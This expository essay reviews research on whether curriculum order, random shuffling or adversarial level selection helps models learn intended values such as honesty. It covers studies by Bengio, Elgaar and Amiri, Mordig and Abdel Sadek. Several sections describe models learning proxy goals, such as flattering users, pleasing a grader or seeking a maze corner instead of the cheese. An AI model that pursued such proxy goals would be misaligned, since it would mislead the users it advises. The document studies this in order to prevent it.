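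The second task was to recognize shapes in small grey images. The easy set contained only regular shapes, such as squares and circles, and the harder set also included stretched ones, such as rectangles and ellipses. Networks that spent the first half of their training on the easy set did best on new images of the harder kind. These networks had seen more images overall than those trained only on the harder set, which could have explained the result. But the researchers also trained networks on both sets mixed together, and those still made more errors, which makes it much more likely that the order itself helped.

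In the third task, a network scored the last word of five-word passages from Wikipedia. The curriculum began with passages containing only the 5,000 most common words and expanded the vocabulary to 20,000 words. Soon after it reached the full vocabulary, the network overtook one that had trained on all 20,000 words throughout. This comparison isolates the effect of order less well, because the curriculum also gave the network more practice on common words.

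Bengio and colleagues suggest that a curriculum works as a continuation method, a general technique for finding the low point of a complicated function. Reducing a network's error during training is like moving downhill across a landscape with many valleys. If the landscape is rough, training can end up in a poor valley close to where it began. A continuation method first smooths the landscape so that only the broad valleys remain, finds a low point there, and follows it while gradually restoring the detail. Easy examples supposedly smooth the landscape. They may also speed up training, because less time is wasted on examples that are noisy or too hard for the network.

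Starting with easy cases helps ethical training only if those cases distinguish the intended value from its likely substitutes. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the grader already believes the truth on 990. If the trainer treats those 990 as easy and puts them first, the model begins with questions that favour honesty and flattery equally. By the time it reaches the ten questions where the two lead to different answers, it may already have settled into flattery.

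### Difficulty scores and pacing

A curriculum needs a difficulty score for each example and a pacing function, which determines how quickly training moves from low scores to high ones. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) defines the pacing function as q(t), where t is the fraction of training completed and q(t) is the position training has reached in the list of examples, sorted by score. Both range from 0 to 1. At each moment, the model trains on a narrow window of examples around position q(t).

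Suppose a trainer has 1,000 ethical cases, ranked from 1 (the easiest) to 1,000. The shopper's jacket might be near rank 1 and the manager's suspected fraud near rank 900. Here are the schedules for the three pacing functions that Elgaar and Amiri mention:

| | Steady: q(t) = t | Fast start: q(t) = √t | Slow start: q(t) = t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank reached after 25% of training | 250 | 500 | 63 |
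| Rank reached after 50% | 500 | 707 | 250 |
| Rank reached after 75% | 750 | 866 | 563 |
| Share of training spent on the easiest 300 cases | 30% | 9% | 55% |
| Share of training spent on the hardest 300 cases | 30% | 51% | 16% |

The bottom two rows matter most for an experiment. With steady pacing, every case gets the same amount of training, so the trainer has changed only the order. The other two schedules also change how much training each case gets. If the slow start produced a more honest model, either the order or the extra practice on simple cases could be the reason.

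Bengio and colleagues define a curriculum differently. In their definition, the trainer adds harder examples without dropping the easy ones. If P(z) is how often example z should appear at the end of training, then at stage λ the example appears with probability

$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z),$$

where the weight W starts somewhere between 0 and 1, never falls, and reaches 1 for every example at the last stage. The examples must also become more varied as training proceeds. By the end, the model is training on the full mix, just as it would with ordinary shuffling.

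Adding harder cases in stages also changes how often each case is used. Suppose the trainer takes the ten cases from the first section and draws 300 examples from cases 1 to 3, then 300 from cases 1 to 6, and then 300 from all ten. On average, case 1 comes up 180 times (100 in the first stage, 50 in the second and 30 in the third), while case 10 comes up 30 times. A fair comparison would train other copies of the model on the same 900 examples, including repeats, in random orders.

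A sorted list and a growing mix could also affect a model's values quite differently. With a sorted list, simple questions about honesty disappear early, and the model may spend the rest of training on dilemmas where concealment has some justification. A growing mix keeps the simple questions in training, so the model continues to see that most questions don't involve such a dilemma.

### Testing curricula on language models

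Elgaar and Amiri ran an unusually thorough test of data order in pretraining. They cut The Pile, a large public collection of text, into samples of 2,048 tokens and trained models on the same samples in different orders. The models had from 14 million to 410 million weights, and each went through 300 billion tokens. For a model with one billion weights, they had the resources to test only random order and one curriculum.

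The three curricula sorted the samples by different measures. The first used the average age at which people learn the words in a sample, and the second used how common the words are. The third used verb variation, which is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. A passage with 16 verbs, 12 of them different, scores 12/4, or 3. All three scores correlated positively with the models' average prediction error on a sample (0.62 to 0.76), so high-scoring samples tended to be harder for the models.

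Elgaar and Amiri's sorted samples don't look much like a school curriculum. When the samples are sorted by verb variation, the easy end includes web-page code and lists, because they contain hardly any verbs, and the hard end includes lists of Spanish verbs with English translations. The most extreme sample for word frequency is a long run of the letter A. Each curriculum also affected when the model saw different sources. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put much of the computer code early and many ordinary web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source.

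Their theoretical argument for curricula concerns noise in the gradient. If hard examples make up a fraction ρ of a random mix, the variance of the gradient is

$$\sigma^2 = (1-\rho)\,v_{\text{easy}} + \rho\,v_{\text{hard}} + \rho(1-\rho)\,\lVert \mu_{\text{easy}}-\mu_{\text{hard}}\rVert^2,$$

where each v is the variance within one group and each μ is that group's average gradient. The last term appears because easy and hard examples pull the weights in different directions. Suppose half the examples are hard, the variances are 2 and 6, and the squared distance between the averages is 8. The variance of the random mix is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. If the trainer puts all the easy examples first, the variance is 2 in the first half of training and 6 in the second. In this example the curriculum makes the early gradients steadier and the later ones no worse.

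The experiments partly supported this. In models with up to 70 million weights, random order often produced noisier gradients than the curricula, especially late in training. In models with up to 160 million weights, random order also made the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction of the next token, deteriorate late in training. The prediction error of these models fell at first and then rose. The curricula largely prevented the deterioration.

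The advantage shrank as the models grew, and at 410 million weights the differences in stability had nearly disappeared. Elgaar and Amiri don't treat the billion-weight runs as evidence of a lasting benefit. They think small models do worse because their output layers lack the capacity to represent language well. Commercial assistants are usually far larger, so this benefit probably matters little for them.

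The effects on ability were uneven too. One grammar test used questions in which a word such as "what" stands for a missing object. The verb-variation curriculum beat random order by 19 percentage points in a model with 31 million weights but was 1.5 points worse in one with 410 million. On a test of phrases such as "at most", the word-frequency curriculum averaged 14 points worse than random order. A curriculum can therefore help one ability and harm another, which is a reason to test a model trained on honesty for changes in its other values.

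To test whether direction mattered, Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variation order for a 31-million-weight model. Its average accuracy on eight general tests was lower than with the original order for most of training, and the curriculum's late advantage over random order disappeared. This is better evidence for the order than the comparison with shuffling alone, since both sorted runs group similar samples together. But the output layer stayed healthier in the reversed run than with random order, so some of the stability seems to come from sorting in either direction. They reversed only one curriculum, at one model size, and doing so also reversed the order of the sources.

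Elgaar and Amiri also used a statistical model to divide the training of their smallest models into phases, according to changes in the weights. The models went through the same sequence of phases under every ordering of the data, and the curricula changed only how long the models spent in each. This bears on the comparison with human development, because ordering the data in stages didn't give these models a new series of developmental stages.

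Human judgments of difficulty may work better than verb counts. In *Beyond Shallow Heuristics*, Toborek, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model using articles from Simple Wikipedia, whose editors write in plain English, as the easy material. Adding these articles had no clear benefit by itself, but putting them first improved the model's predictions, especially on simple text. Curricula based on shallow measures of difficulty gave no consistent improvement over random order. This is encouraging for having people rank ethical cases by difficulty, although people may agree more readily about plain English than about ethics.

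These experiments show that order can affect how well small models learn language. They did not measure dispositions such as honesty, so they do not show whether an ordered set of ethical cases makes a model more honest. Other studies of curricula have found no benefit or even harm.

### Raising a model

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to values. They object to the usual practice of giving a model most of its abilities in pretraining and aligning it afterwards. In their view, this produces superficial good behaviour that users can bypass with clever prompts and that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally damage. They want developers to build values into the training text from the first token, so that a model's values become hard to separate from its knowledge and skills.

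Order is one part of the plan. A child learns to count before studying advanced mathematics, and Aydin and colleagues think that a model should likewise meet simple concepts before complex ones. They give honesty as an example:

1. Early in training, the model reads simple definitions of honesty.
2. In the middle, it reads historical examples of corruption and its consequences.
3. Later, it reads about complex ethical dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

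A reporter who considers lying to gain access to a dangerous factory faces a dilemma only because honesty matters. A model that reads many such stories before it has learned why honesty matters might conclude that honesty is just one option among several. The historical cases would come between the abstract definition and these dilemmas, and would connect the definition with the harm that dishonesty does.

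Aydin and colleagues want to rewrite the whole training corpus, so ethical dilemmas are only a small part of their plan. The model would read everything from the point of view of a single "I", so that *Moby Dick* might begin with "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*". Facts would come with experiences and conversations. Instead of an encyclopedia article about forestry, the model might read about a kind grandfather who explains how to manage a forest and why it deserves care. An existing language model would do the rewriting. Aydin and colleagues admit that malicious users can manipulate such a model, but they expect it to behave well when none are present.

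The proposal acknowledges that developers would have to choose the values before training begins, and that the finished model might be harder to adapt to different products. The hope is that the rewritten text can convey values without anyone having to write a complete list of them, much as children become decent without learning a formal code. But somebody still has to decide which values the text should teach. Using an existing model to rewrite the text is also risky. If that model flatters people slightly too often, it could write the habit into the entire corpus, and by the proposal's own logic a habit learned so early would be hard to remove.

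The proposal contains no experiment. Aydin and colleagues say they aim to provide "food for thought" rather than concrete solutions, and they accept that early alignment may need to work alongside later safeguards. Tests of early and late value training bear on their claim that values should come first, but don't address whether values should be taught from easy to hard cases.

A model trained according to the full plan might become more honest even if the order of the material contributed nothing. The plan also adds first-person narration and moral lessons and moves the material to pretraining, and any of these changes could explain the improvement. A test of the order could train copies of the model on the same rewritten corpus in the planned sequence, in random order, and with the dilemmas first and the definitions last. If the copies that began with dilemmas turned out as honest as those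 that began with definitions, the analogy with a child learning to count would be much weaker.

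## The case for random order and a varied mix

Researchers have compared planned and random orders many times, though mostly with images, puzzles and mathematics problems rather than questions of honesty. Many of the results favour the view that order adds little once the training set contains a good mix of cases, so developers should improve the mix and keep shuffling. Some supporters of this view also argue that mixing different kinds of case helps in itself, because the learner has to tell them apart. The evidence that order adds little comes from machine learning, while much of the evidence that mixing helps comes from experiments on people.

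### A large test on images

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 models to classify photographs. They scored each image's difficulty by how reliably other networks trained without it could classify it. Training began with part of the dataset, and one of 180 pacing functions set how quickly more images were added. They tried each pacing function with the easiest images first, the hardest first, and a random order. The random order shows whether any benefit comes from the order of the images or just from starting with a small dataset and expanding it.

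With the usual amount of training, about 100 passes through the data, the three orders did about equally well, and none was significantly better than ordinary shuffling. Many schedules beat the average ordinary run, but some were bound to be lucky. If 180 schedules were all equally good, the best would still score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore did 540 ordinary runs and divided them into 180 groups of three. When they compared the best schedule with the best group, the apparent advantage disappeared.

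A possible reason is that networks already learn easy examples first. When the images were shuffled as usual, networks with similar designs learned to classify them in much the same order as one another. Showing a network the hardest images first made it learn difficult images sooner, but its final accuracy was about the same.

Easy-first training did help in two situations, one of which was very short training. When the network was trained for only one or five passes through the data, starting with easy images improved its accuracy, and the benefit was larger when training was shorter. With a single pass, gradually expanding the dataset in random order also beat ordinary training, so the easy-first order explains only part of the gain.

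The other was training on wrong labels. The researchers scrambled between 20 and 80 percent of the labels, and easy-first training then did best by a large margin. But at 20 and 60 percent, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images. That benefit comes from selection, so a trainer could get it by removing the bad examples and shuffling the rest. Research on preference training has similarly found that removing the hardest examples matters more than sorting them. With ethical cases, however, a model may do equally badly on a mislabelled case and a correctly labelled hard one, so a filter could remove both.

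Wu and colleagues warn against applying their results to very different tasks, since they chose to test many curricula on a few image datasets. Curricula might help more with language models, which, unlike image classifiers, can combine simple steps into a longer argument.

### Arithmetic and logic puzzles

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* with three kinds of problem that can be made harder one step at a time.

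- In the chain problems, each step uses the result of the one before. Joshua has 15 metres of rope, gets 14 more from Chris, and then has 5 more than Alex. To find how much Alex has, the model calculates 15 + 14 = 29 and then 29 − 5 = 24. This problem has a difficulty of 2 because it takes two steps.
- In the totals problems, several people each have some objects and the model adds them up. The difficulty is the number of people.
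- In knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Henry says that Samuel isn't a knight, Alexander says that Henry is a knave, and Samuel says that if Alexander is a knave then Henry is a knight. The only consistent answer is that Henry is the knave and the other two are knights. The difficulty is the number of characters.

A curriculum ought to do well here. A five-step chain contains a four-step chain, so a model that has mastered four steps has only one more to learn.

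The researchers trained six models with between 0.6 and 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and, separately, reinforcement learning with a reward mainly for correct answers. They trained each model on five schedules with the same number of weight updates. The table describes the schedules and gives the share of training each one spent on the easiest and hardest levels of the chain problems. The shares follow from the published settings, in which the final stage lasted twice as long as the others.

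| Schedule | Problems used at each stage | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All five levels, mixed | 20% | 20% |
| Rising | One level at a time, starting with the easiest | 17% | 33% |
| Falling | One level at a time, starting with the hardest | 33% | 17% |
| Expanding upward | The easiest level, with harder ones added | 41% | 7% |
| Expanding downward | The hardest level, with easier ones added | 7% | 41% |

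The schedules therefore differed in how much practice each level got as well as in order, but none of them clearly won.

The main test used problems harder than any in training. The models trained on chains of one to five steps and then attempted chains of up to 18. For totals, the training problems had two to ten people and the test went up to 19. For the puzzles, training used three to six characters and the test went up to ten. Here are the results for chains of 11 or more steps after reinforcement learning:

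| Model | Before training | Random order | Rising difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 69% | 75% | 76% |

Training made a large difference to some models, but the order hardly mattered. On totals with 16 or more people, the curriculum was one or two points worse than random order for both Llama models and the smallest Qwen model. The other schedules gave similar results, and so did the knights-and-knaves puzzles. Answer length was also about the same under every schedule.

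The type of training mattered more than the order of the examples. Reinforcement learning generally improved accuracy on the harder problems if the model had some ability to begin with. Supervised fine-tuning sometimes made models worse than before any training, on both the totals and the puzzles. Mordig and colleagues conclude that feedback on final answers is a much more useful signal than the ordering.

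Before training, the smallest Llama model solved only 4 percent of the totals with ten people. After reinforcement learning in random order it solved 94 percent, the same as with the curriculum. The random mix included easy totals from the start, so the model could presumably learn from those until it began to succeed at harder ones. Even if a model learns nothing from cases it always fails, a trainer who includes enough easy cases may not need to put them first.

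Mordig and colleagues list several limits to their study. The problems are artificial, without the ambiguity of ordinary language, and much larger models might behave differently. They did not measure whether a curriculum helps a model learn faster, even if its final accuracy is no better. They tested only fixed schedules, so one that adjusts difficulty to the model's current performance could still do better.

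### When order changes the result

Other experiments on language models have found larger effects, but the best order varied. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, trained three models on mathematics and found that whether it was better to start with easy or hard problems depended on the model and the task. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, gave a small Qwen model the same amount of training under three schedules. The easy-to-hard curriculum did best on Sudoku, with 20.5 percent accuracy against 16.4 for random order. Random order did best on programming, with 60.7 percent against 58.0. On school mathematics, a curriculum in which random examples replaced half of each stage did best.

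They explain the differences by how much training on one level of difficulty helps with another. If $g_i$ is the gradient for level i, the effect of training on level j is

$$\mathrm{Re}(i,j)=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{g_i\cdot g_i}.$$

A value of 1 means that a small step of training on level j improves level i as much as training on level i itself would. A value of 0.2 means a fifth as much improvement, and a negative value means harm. Training on the hardest Sudoku puzzles kept improving the model on easier ones, so it could safely finish with hard puzzles alone. In mathematics and programming this transfer was much weaker, and the model needed to return to easier problems. If dilemmas about confidentiality do little to maintain plain honesty, then ending a sorted list of ethical cases with those dilemmas risks weakening the model's plain honesty.

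Some training orders reported as better may also have won by luck. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 761 fine-tuning runs on competition mathematics. They trained models on pairs of skills, such as algebra and combinatorics, one after the other, and tried both orders. The largest difference between orders was 6.2 percentage points in the combined accuracy on both skills. When they repeated that experiment twice, the same order won by only 1.5 points in one repeat, and the opposite order won by 1.0 in the other.

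Mixing the two skills beat training on one after the other by 4.8 points in combined accuracy, and it did better for all six pairs. About three quarters of the benefit came from the skill that the separate training had taught first, which the model had partly forgotten by the end of training. Doubling the number of problems for a single skill raised accuracy on that skill by 4.6 points on average, about twice the benefit per skill of mixing. These results support the view that the contents of the training set matter more than their order, as long as the trainer doesn't teach the skills in separate blocks.

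Shuffling can make results less stable. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes models that learned to write designs for neural networks. At three of five steps in the training, the best result from random order matched or beat the best result from a curriculum. But results from random order varied more from one pass to the next, and after one pass none of the 15 designs worked. This may matter less to a developer who can keep only the best version of a model than to one who has to stop at a fixed point.

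### Mixed practice in people

When psychologists study "random practice", they usually compare a mixture of several tasks with blocked practice, in which the learner finishes one task before starting the next. They call the mixture interleaved practice, and in research on movement they call its effect contextual interference. Because blocked practice groups tasks by type rather than by difficulty, these experiments test the value of a mix more directly than they test an easy-to-hard curriculum.

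*High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic experiment by Shea and Morgan. Participants learned three tasks that involved knocking down barriers in a set order as quickly as possible. Those who practised one task at a time were faster during practice, but they were the slowest when the researchers later tested everyone with the tasks in random order, so progress during training was a misleading way to judge the methods.

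Czyż and colleagues pooled 54 studies with 2,068 participants who took a test at least a day after practice. The standardized mean difference (the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation) was 0.63 in favour of random practice, so the average person in the random group did better than about 74 percent of the blocked group. A related analysis, *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning* (2024), found a difference of 0.55 on new tasks.

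The difference varied widely around this average. It was 0.92 in laboratory studies but only 0.23 in sports lessons and other practical settings, where it could easily be due to chance. When the researchers removed three unusual results from the practical studies, it fell to almost exactly zero. Practical skills may already be demanding enough that mixing them overloads a beginner. The difference was large for people over 60 (1.45) and negligible for those under 18 (0.02), although the variation between age groups was not statistically significant.

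Experiments on learning categories are closer to the problem of recognizing different ethical situations. Brunmair and Richter (2019), in *Similarity matters*, describe a study by Kornell and Bjork in which people looked at six landscapes by each of 12 painters. Half of the painters had their six paintings shown together, while the paintings by the other half were mixed. Participants were later better at identifying who had painted a new landscape when it was by one of the painters whose work had been mixed.

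Across 59 studies of this kind, Brunmair and Richter found an average benefit of 0.42 standard deviations for interleaving. The benefit was 0.67 for paintings and 0.34 for mathematics, but for words, blocked practice was better by 0.39. Interleaving helped more when the categories resembled one another and when the examples within each category varied.

A trial in schools raises doubts about how long the benefit lasts. Kremer, Gray-Lobe and colleagues (2023), in *A Year of Desirable Difficulties*, randomly assigned 62 Nigerian primary schools to blocked or interleaved mathematics practice. Interleaving improved end-of-term test scores by 0.28 standard deviations, but on a test of the whole year's material the difference was only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Pupils in both groups had regular revision lessons and exams that mixed topics, which may have helped those with blocked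 practice catch up. The interleaved practice also spread each topic over more days, so even the end-of-term gains may not come from mixing alone.

### Why a mix might help tell cases apart

Interleaving may work by putting similar examples from different categories side by side, so the learner notices how they differ. Blocked practice draws attention to what the examples in one category share. This would explain why interleaving helps people tell apart painters with similar styles, and why blocking can be better when the members of a category look so different that the learner struggles to see what they have in common.

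Mixing also forces learners to work out what type each problem is. Rohrer (2009), in *The Effects of Spacing and Mixing Practice Problems*, points out that students with blocked exercises can assume that every problem uses the method from the latest lesson, while those with a mixed set have to choose the method themselves. In an earlier experiment, described in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007), students did far better a week later if they had practised with mixed problem types.

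Ethical cases often require the same choice. A landlord wants an advertisement that leaves out the damp, and a man wants a message to his wife that leaves out her surprise party. Both requests hide a fact, but only the first would lead somebody into a bad contract. After 50 cases like the landlord's, a learner could get every answer right by refusing to leave anything out, but that rule would give the wrong answer for the surprise party.

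A language model doesn't compare two neighbouring cases the way a person does, but the effect on its weights could be similar. In a batch that contains both cases, a change that makes the model refuse every request to omit something lowers the error on one and raises it on the other, so training favours changes that depend on the difference between them. In a long block of landlord cases, no case counteracts the general refusal, and the model may have to unlearn it later. Varied training environments seem to help models generalize for a related reason, because a shortcut that works in one environment often fails in another.

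Some of the benefit people get from mixed practice may come from the effort of recalling a method after a gap, which a model does not make between updates. Developers already shuffle their data, so the human studies give them no new technique. The studies are mainly a reason to avoid a curriculum that teaches one virtue at a time, such as a month of honesty cases followed by a month of privacy cases.

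### Why puzzles may be a poor guide to ethics

The strongest objection to this argument is that puzzles with checkable answers leave out much of what makes value training difficult. Mordig and colleagues tested whether a model could apply the same rules to longer problems. Two training orders could produce models with the same accuracy on such a test, even if one model was honest and the other had a proxy goal such as pleasing the grader.

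The order of training tasks may also affect the feedback a model receives. A program marks a sum the same way throughout training. But when a person or another model judges ethical answers, a model that learns early to sound caring could earn high marks for its tone before it has learned to point out problems, such as a flaw in a business plan. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen the habit of relying on tone, and results on puzzles with exact answers don't rule this out.

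Disputed cases are a further problem because the training data on them may be inconsistent. Chen and colleagues split a set of mathematics problems in half and added one to the answers in the second half, so the two halves followed incompatible rules. Among the model's answers that fitted one of the two rules, 41 percent followed the altered rule after shuffled training, compared with 87 percent when the altered half came last. The model's overall ability to solve the problems changed much less. In a milder version, one half gave answers as numerals and the other spelled them out, and the order again affected which style the model used. The effect disappeared when each question specified the style.

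Something similar could happen with the family that wants to hide a grandmother's diagnosis. If half the graders favour the family's wishes and half favour telling her, training on one group's cases after the other's could decide which answer the model gives. An easy-to-hard list might do this by accident, for example if ordinary annotators wrote the simple cases and medical ethicists wrote the difficult ones. Shuffling would prevent either group's cases from all coming last, and stating the relevant circumstances in each case might remove much of the conflict. However, the experiment used only two deliberately constructed rules, and ethical disagreements rarely divide so clearly.

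This reply shows that order could matter for values even if it makes no difference to arithmetic, but it doesn't show that easy cases should come first. Random order also doesn't make up for a poor mix. In the earlier set of 1,000 questions, only ten distinguish honesty from flattery. If the trainer draws random batches of 32, about 72 percent of them contain none of those ten, so the model gets no correction on that distinction from those batches, however well the trainer shuffles.

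## The case for choosing training situations that expose a wrong goal

If only ten of 1,000 training questions distinguish honesty from flattery, ordering them by a curriculum or shuffling them well doesn't add any more. Some researchers think the number of such cases matters more than their order. They think a model reliably learns the intended goal only if it trains often enough on situations in which a wrong goal does badly, so they have a program search for these situations during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems that support this idea and tested it on simulated mice.

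### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

A simulated mouse moves through a maze on a 13-by-13 grid. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, or slightly less if it takes longer. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner take the same moves. If the cheese later appears somewhere else, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner will still run there efficiently, but it won't find the cheese.

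Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each arrangement of walls, mouse and cheese a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a best way of pursuing the true goal, and distinguishing otherwise. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so training on that level does not favor pursuing the cheese over the corner. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually makes the level distinguishing, but not if walls seal the cheese off, because then every route scores zero on the true goal.

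Ethical cases can also differ in whether they expose a wrong goal. A shopper who only wants to know whether a jacket is waterproof will be pleased by the truth, so honesty and pleasing the user lead to the same answer. The two goals lead to different answers when a founder hopes for praise of a flawed business plan, and that case can expose the wrong goal as long as the grading rewards honesty.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

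Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest average reward over the training levels. Minimax regret uses a different standard. Regret is the gap between the best achievable result in a situation and the result the learner gets. If V(π; θ) is the reward that policy π earns on average in level θ, its regret there is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

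Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\,G(\pi;\theta).$$

In practice, this becomes a game in which a program called the adversary picks levels where the mouse's regret is high, the mouse trains on them, and the adversary picks again.

Suppose there are 1,000 training levels and the cheese is away from the corner in ten of them, or 1 percent. One mouse always goes to the corner. Another always goes for the cheese but is clumsy, and fails in 2 percent of its attempts at every level. After release, the cheese is away from the corner in 90 percent of levels. Ignoring the small bonus for speed, the two mice compare as follows:

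| | Corner-seeking mouse | Clumsy cheese-seeking mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in training | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Average loss compared with a perfect mouse | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Regret in the level an adversary would pick | 1 | 0.02 |
| Average reward after release | 0.10 | 0.98 |

A trainer who looks only at the average would choose the corner-seeking mouse. An adversary would send that mouse to one of the ten distinguishing levels, where it gets no reward, and would keep doing so until the mouse learned to look for the cheese.

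An adversary that chooses the training levels where the mouse earns least tends to pick mazes that no mouse could solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, under most training mixes about 80 percent of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, and the mice performed badly everywhere. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because even a perfect mouse would fail an unsolvable level, so the regret is zero. Similarly, an ethical case in which every possible response is about equally bad has low regret, however agonizing it is. Choosing cases by regret is therefore quite different from ordering them from easy to hard.

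### The two theorems

Training never finds exactly the best policy, so both theorems allow a small shortfall, ε. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after release. Rewards range from 0 to 1. In each distinguishing level, at least one policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses more than some amount C.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training on the average. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly after release and satisfies both

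$$V(\pi;\text{train})\ge \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\text{train})-\varepsilon
\quad\text{and}\quad
V(\pi;\text{release})<\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\text{release})-\beta C.$$

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α, within the permitted shortfall. The corner-seeking mouse is an example, with α = 0.01 and any ε of at least 0.01. The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy, and whether it does depends on what the network learns most easily.

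The second theorem concerns minimax regret. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy could in principle act perfectly in every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that, then for every mix of levels Λ,

$$V(\pi;\Lambda)\ge \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda)-\varepsilon.$$

This follows because an average of regrets can't exceed the largest one. The clumsy mouse's regret is never above 0.02, so it stays within 0.02 of perfect wherever the cheese appears.

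The trainer doesn't need to know what the proxy goal is or which levels would expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse, that a policy within ε of the best under every possible mix of levels has a worst-case regret of at most ε. If the adversary is imperfect and finds levels whose regret is only within δ of the worst, the bound becomes ε + δ.

These results are strong, but they describe a policy that training may not reach, and they cover only the levels the adversary can produce.

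### Three training methods in three worlds

Researchers call this kind of training unsupervised environment design, because a program designs the training situations without a person writing a curriculum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two versions of it with the standard method:

- Domain randomization, the standard method, keeps generating levels from a fixed mix and trains the mouse on them. It is the closest of the three to ordinary shuffled training.
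- Prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it generates new levels, estimates the mouse's regret on them and stores those with the highest regret. In other rounds it trains the mouse on levels from the store.
- Level editing, in a version called ACCEL, also makes 12 small random changes to each level it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. It keeps the altered levels that have high regret.

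In the main experiments, the edits couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, but they could quickly produce many variants of a distinguishing level already in the store.

Both regret-based methods require the best possible score in a level. The researchers tried calculating it exactly, which works only because the mazes are simple, and estimating it from the highest score the mouse had achieved in that level.

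The first world is the maze with cheese in the corner. The second adds a dish, which holds the cheese in non-distinguishing levels but usually doesn't in distinguishing ones. Touching the dish ends the attempt, so a mouse that goes for an empty dish gets nothing. In the third, the mouse earns rewards by opening chests, each of which uses up one key. The proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, so a mouse that values keys still does well. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so such a mouse wastes time gathering keys it can't use.

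The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent and tested the trained mice on distinguishing levels.

| World | Domain randomization | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% | All worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Worked from about 1% | Most did better than domain randomization at very low shares, even when it trained for much longer |
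| Keys and chests | Learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% | Level editing worked at every share tested with exact regret, but with estimated regret it did worse than domain randomization |

Level editing with exact regret worked in all three worlds even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When no distinguishing level ever came up, level editing could still succeed if the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese away from the corner. Prioritized replay with estimated regret was generally the weakest of the regret-based methods, because it depends on a distinguishing level coming up by chance and then being identified.

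Mice that missed the cheese still did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, so a lack of skill alone doesn't explain the failures. The results also depended on how conspicuous the proxy was. In the main experiments, the mouse's input marked the dish six times and the cheese once. When it marked each once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low shares. In a request for advice, the user's hopes are often as conspicuous as the dish was in the main experiments, which may make pleasing the user an easy goal to learn.

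Longer training was only a partial substitute for better selection. With cheese on a dish and a share of 0.1 percent, domain randomization gradually recovered after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it didn't reach in 1,500 million steps the level that most regret-based methods reached in 200 million. But the regret-based methods took nearly twice as long to run for the same number of steps, because they also had to test levels they didn't train on.

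### Why the method failed with keys and chests

The failure in the third world came from the estimate of regret. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level, since it runs out of keys in one and chests in the other. Suppose it now averages one chest in a distinguishing level and has never opened more. The true regret is about 2, but the estimate is 0 because it subtracts the current average from the best score so far. In a familiar level, the mouse has once opened all three chests and now averages 2.5, so the estimate is 0.5. The adversary therefore chooses the familiar level over the one that would expose the wrong goal.

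Such errors were likely because chests are scarce in distinguishing levels, so the mouse seldom gets a high score by luck. Level editing added to the errors by filling the store with variants of the wrongly chosen levels. The same method worked when it used exact regret.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found similar problems with two common estimates of regret, which they examined on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task. The estimates tended to follow how often the agent succeeded rather than how much it could still improve, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing levels by learnability instead. Learnability is the quantity p(1 − p) from difficulty filtering, where p is the agent's success rate. This method outperformed the regret-based ones in four test environments, and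 *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts it for a newer system.

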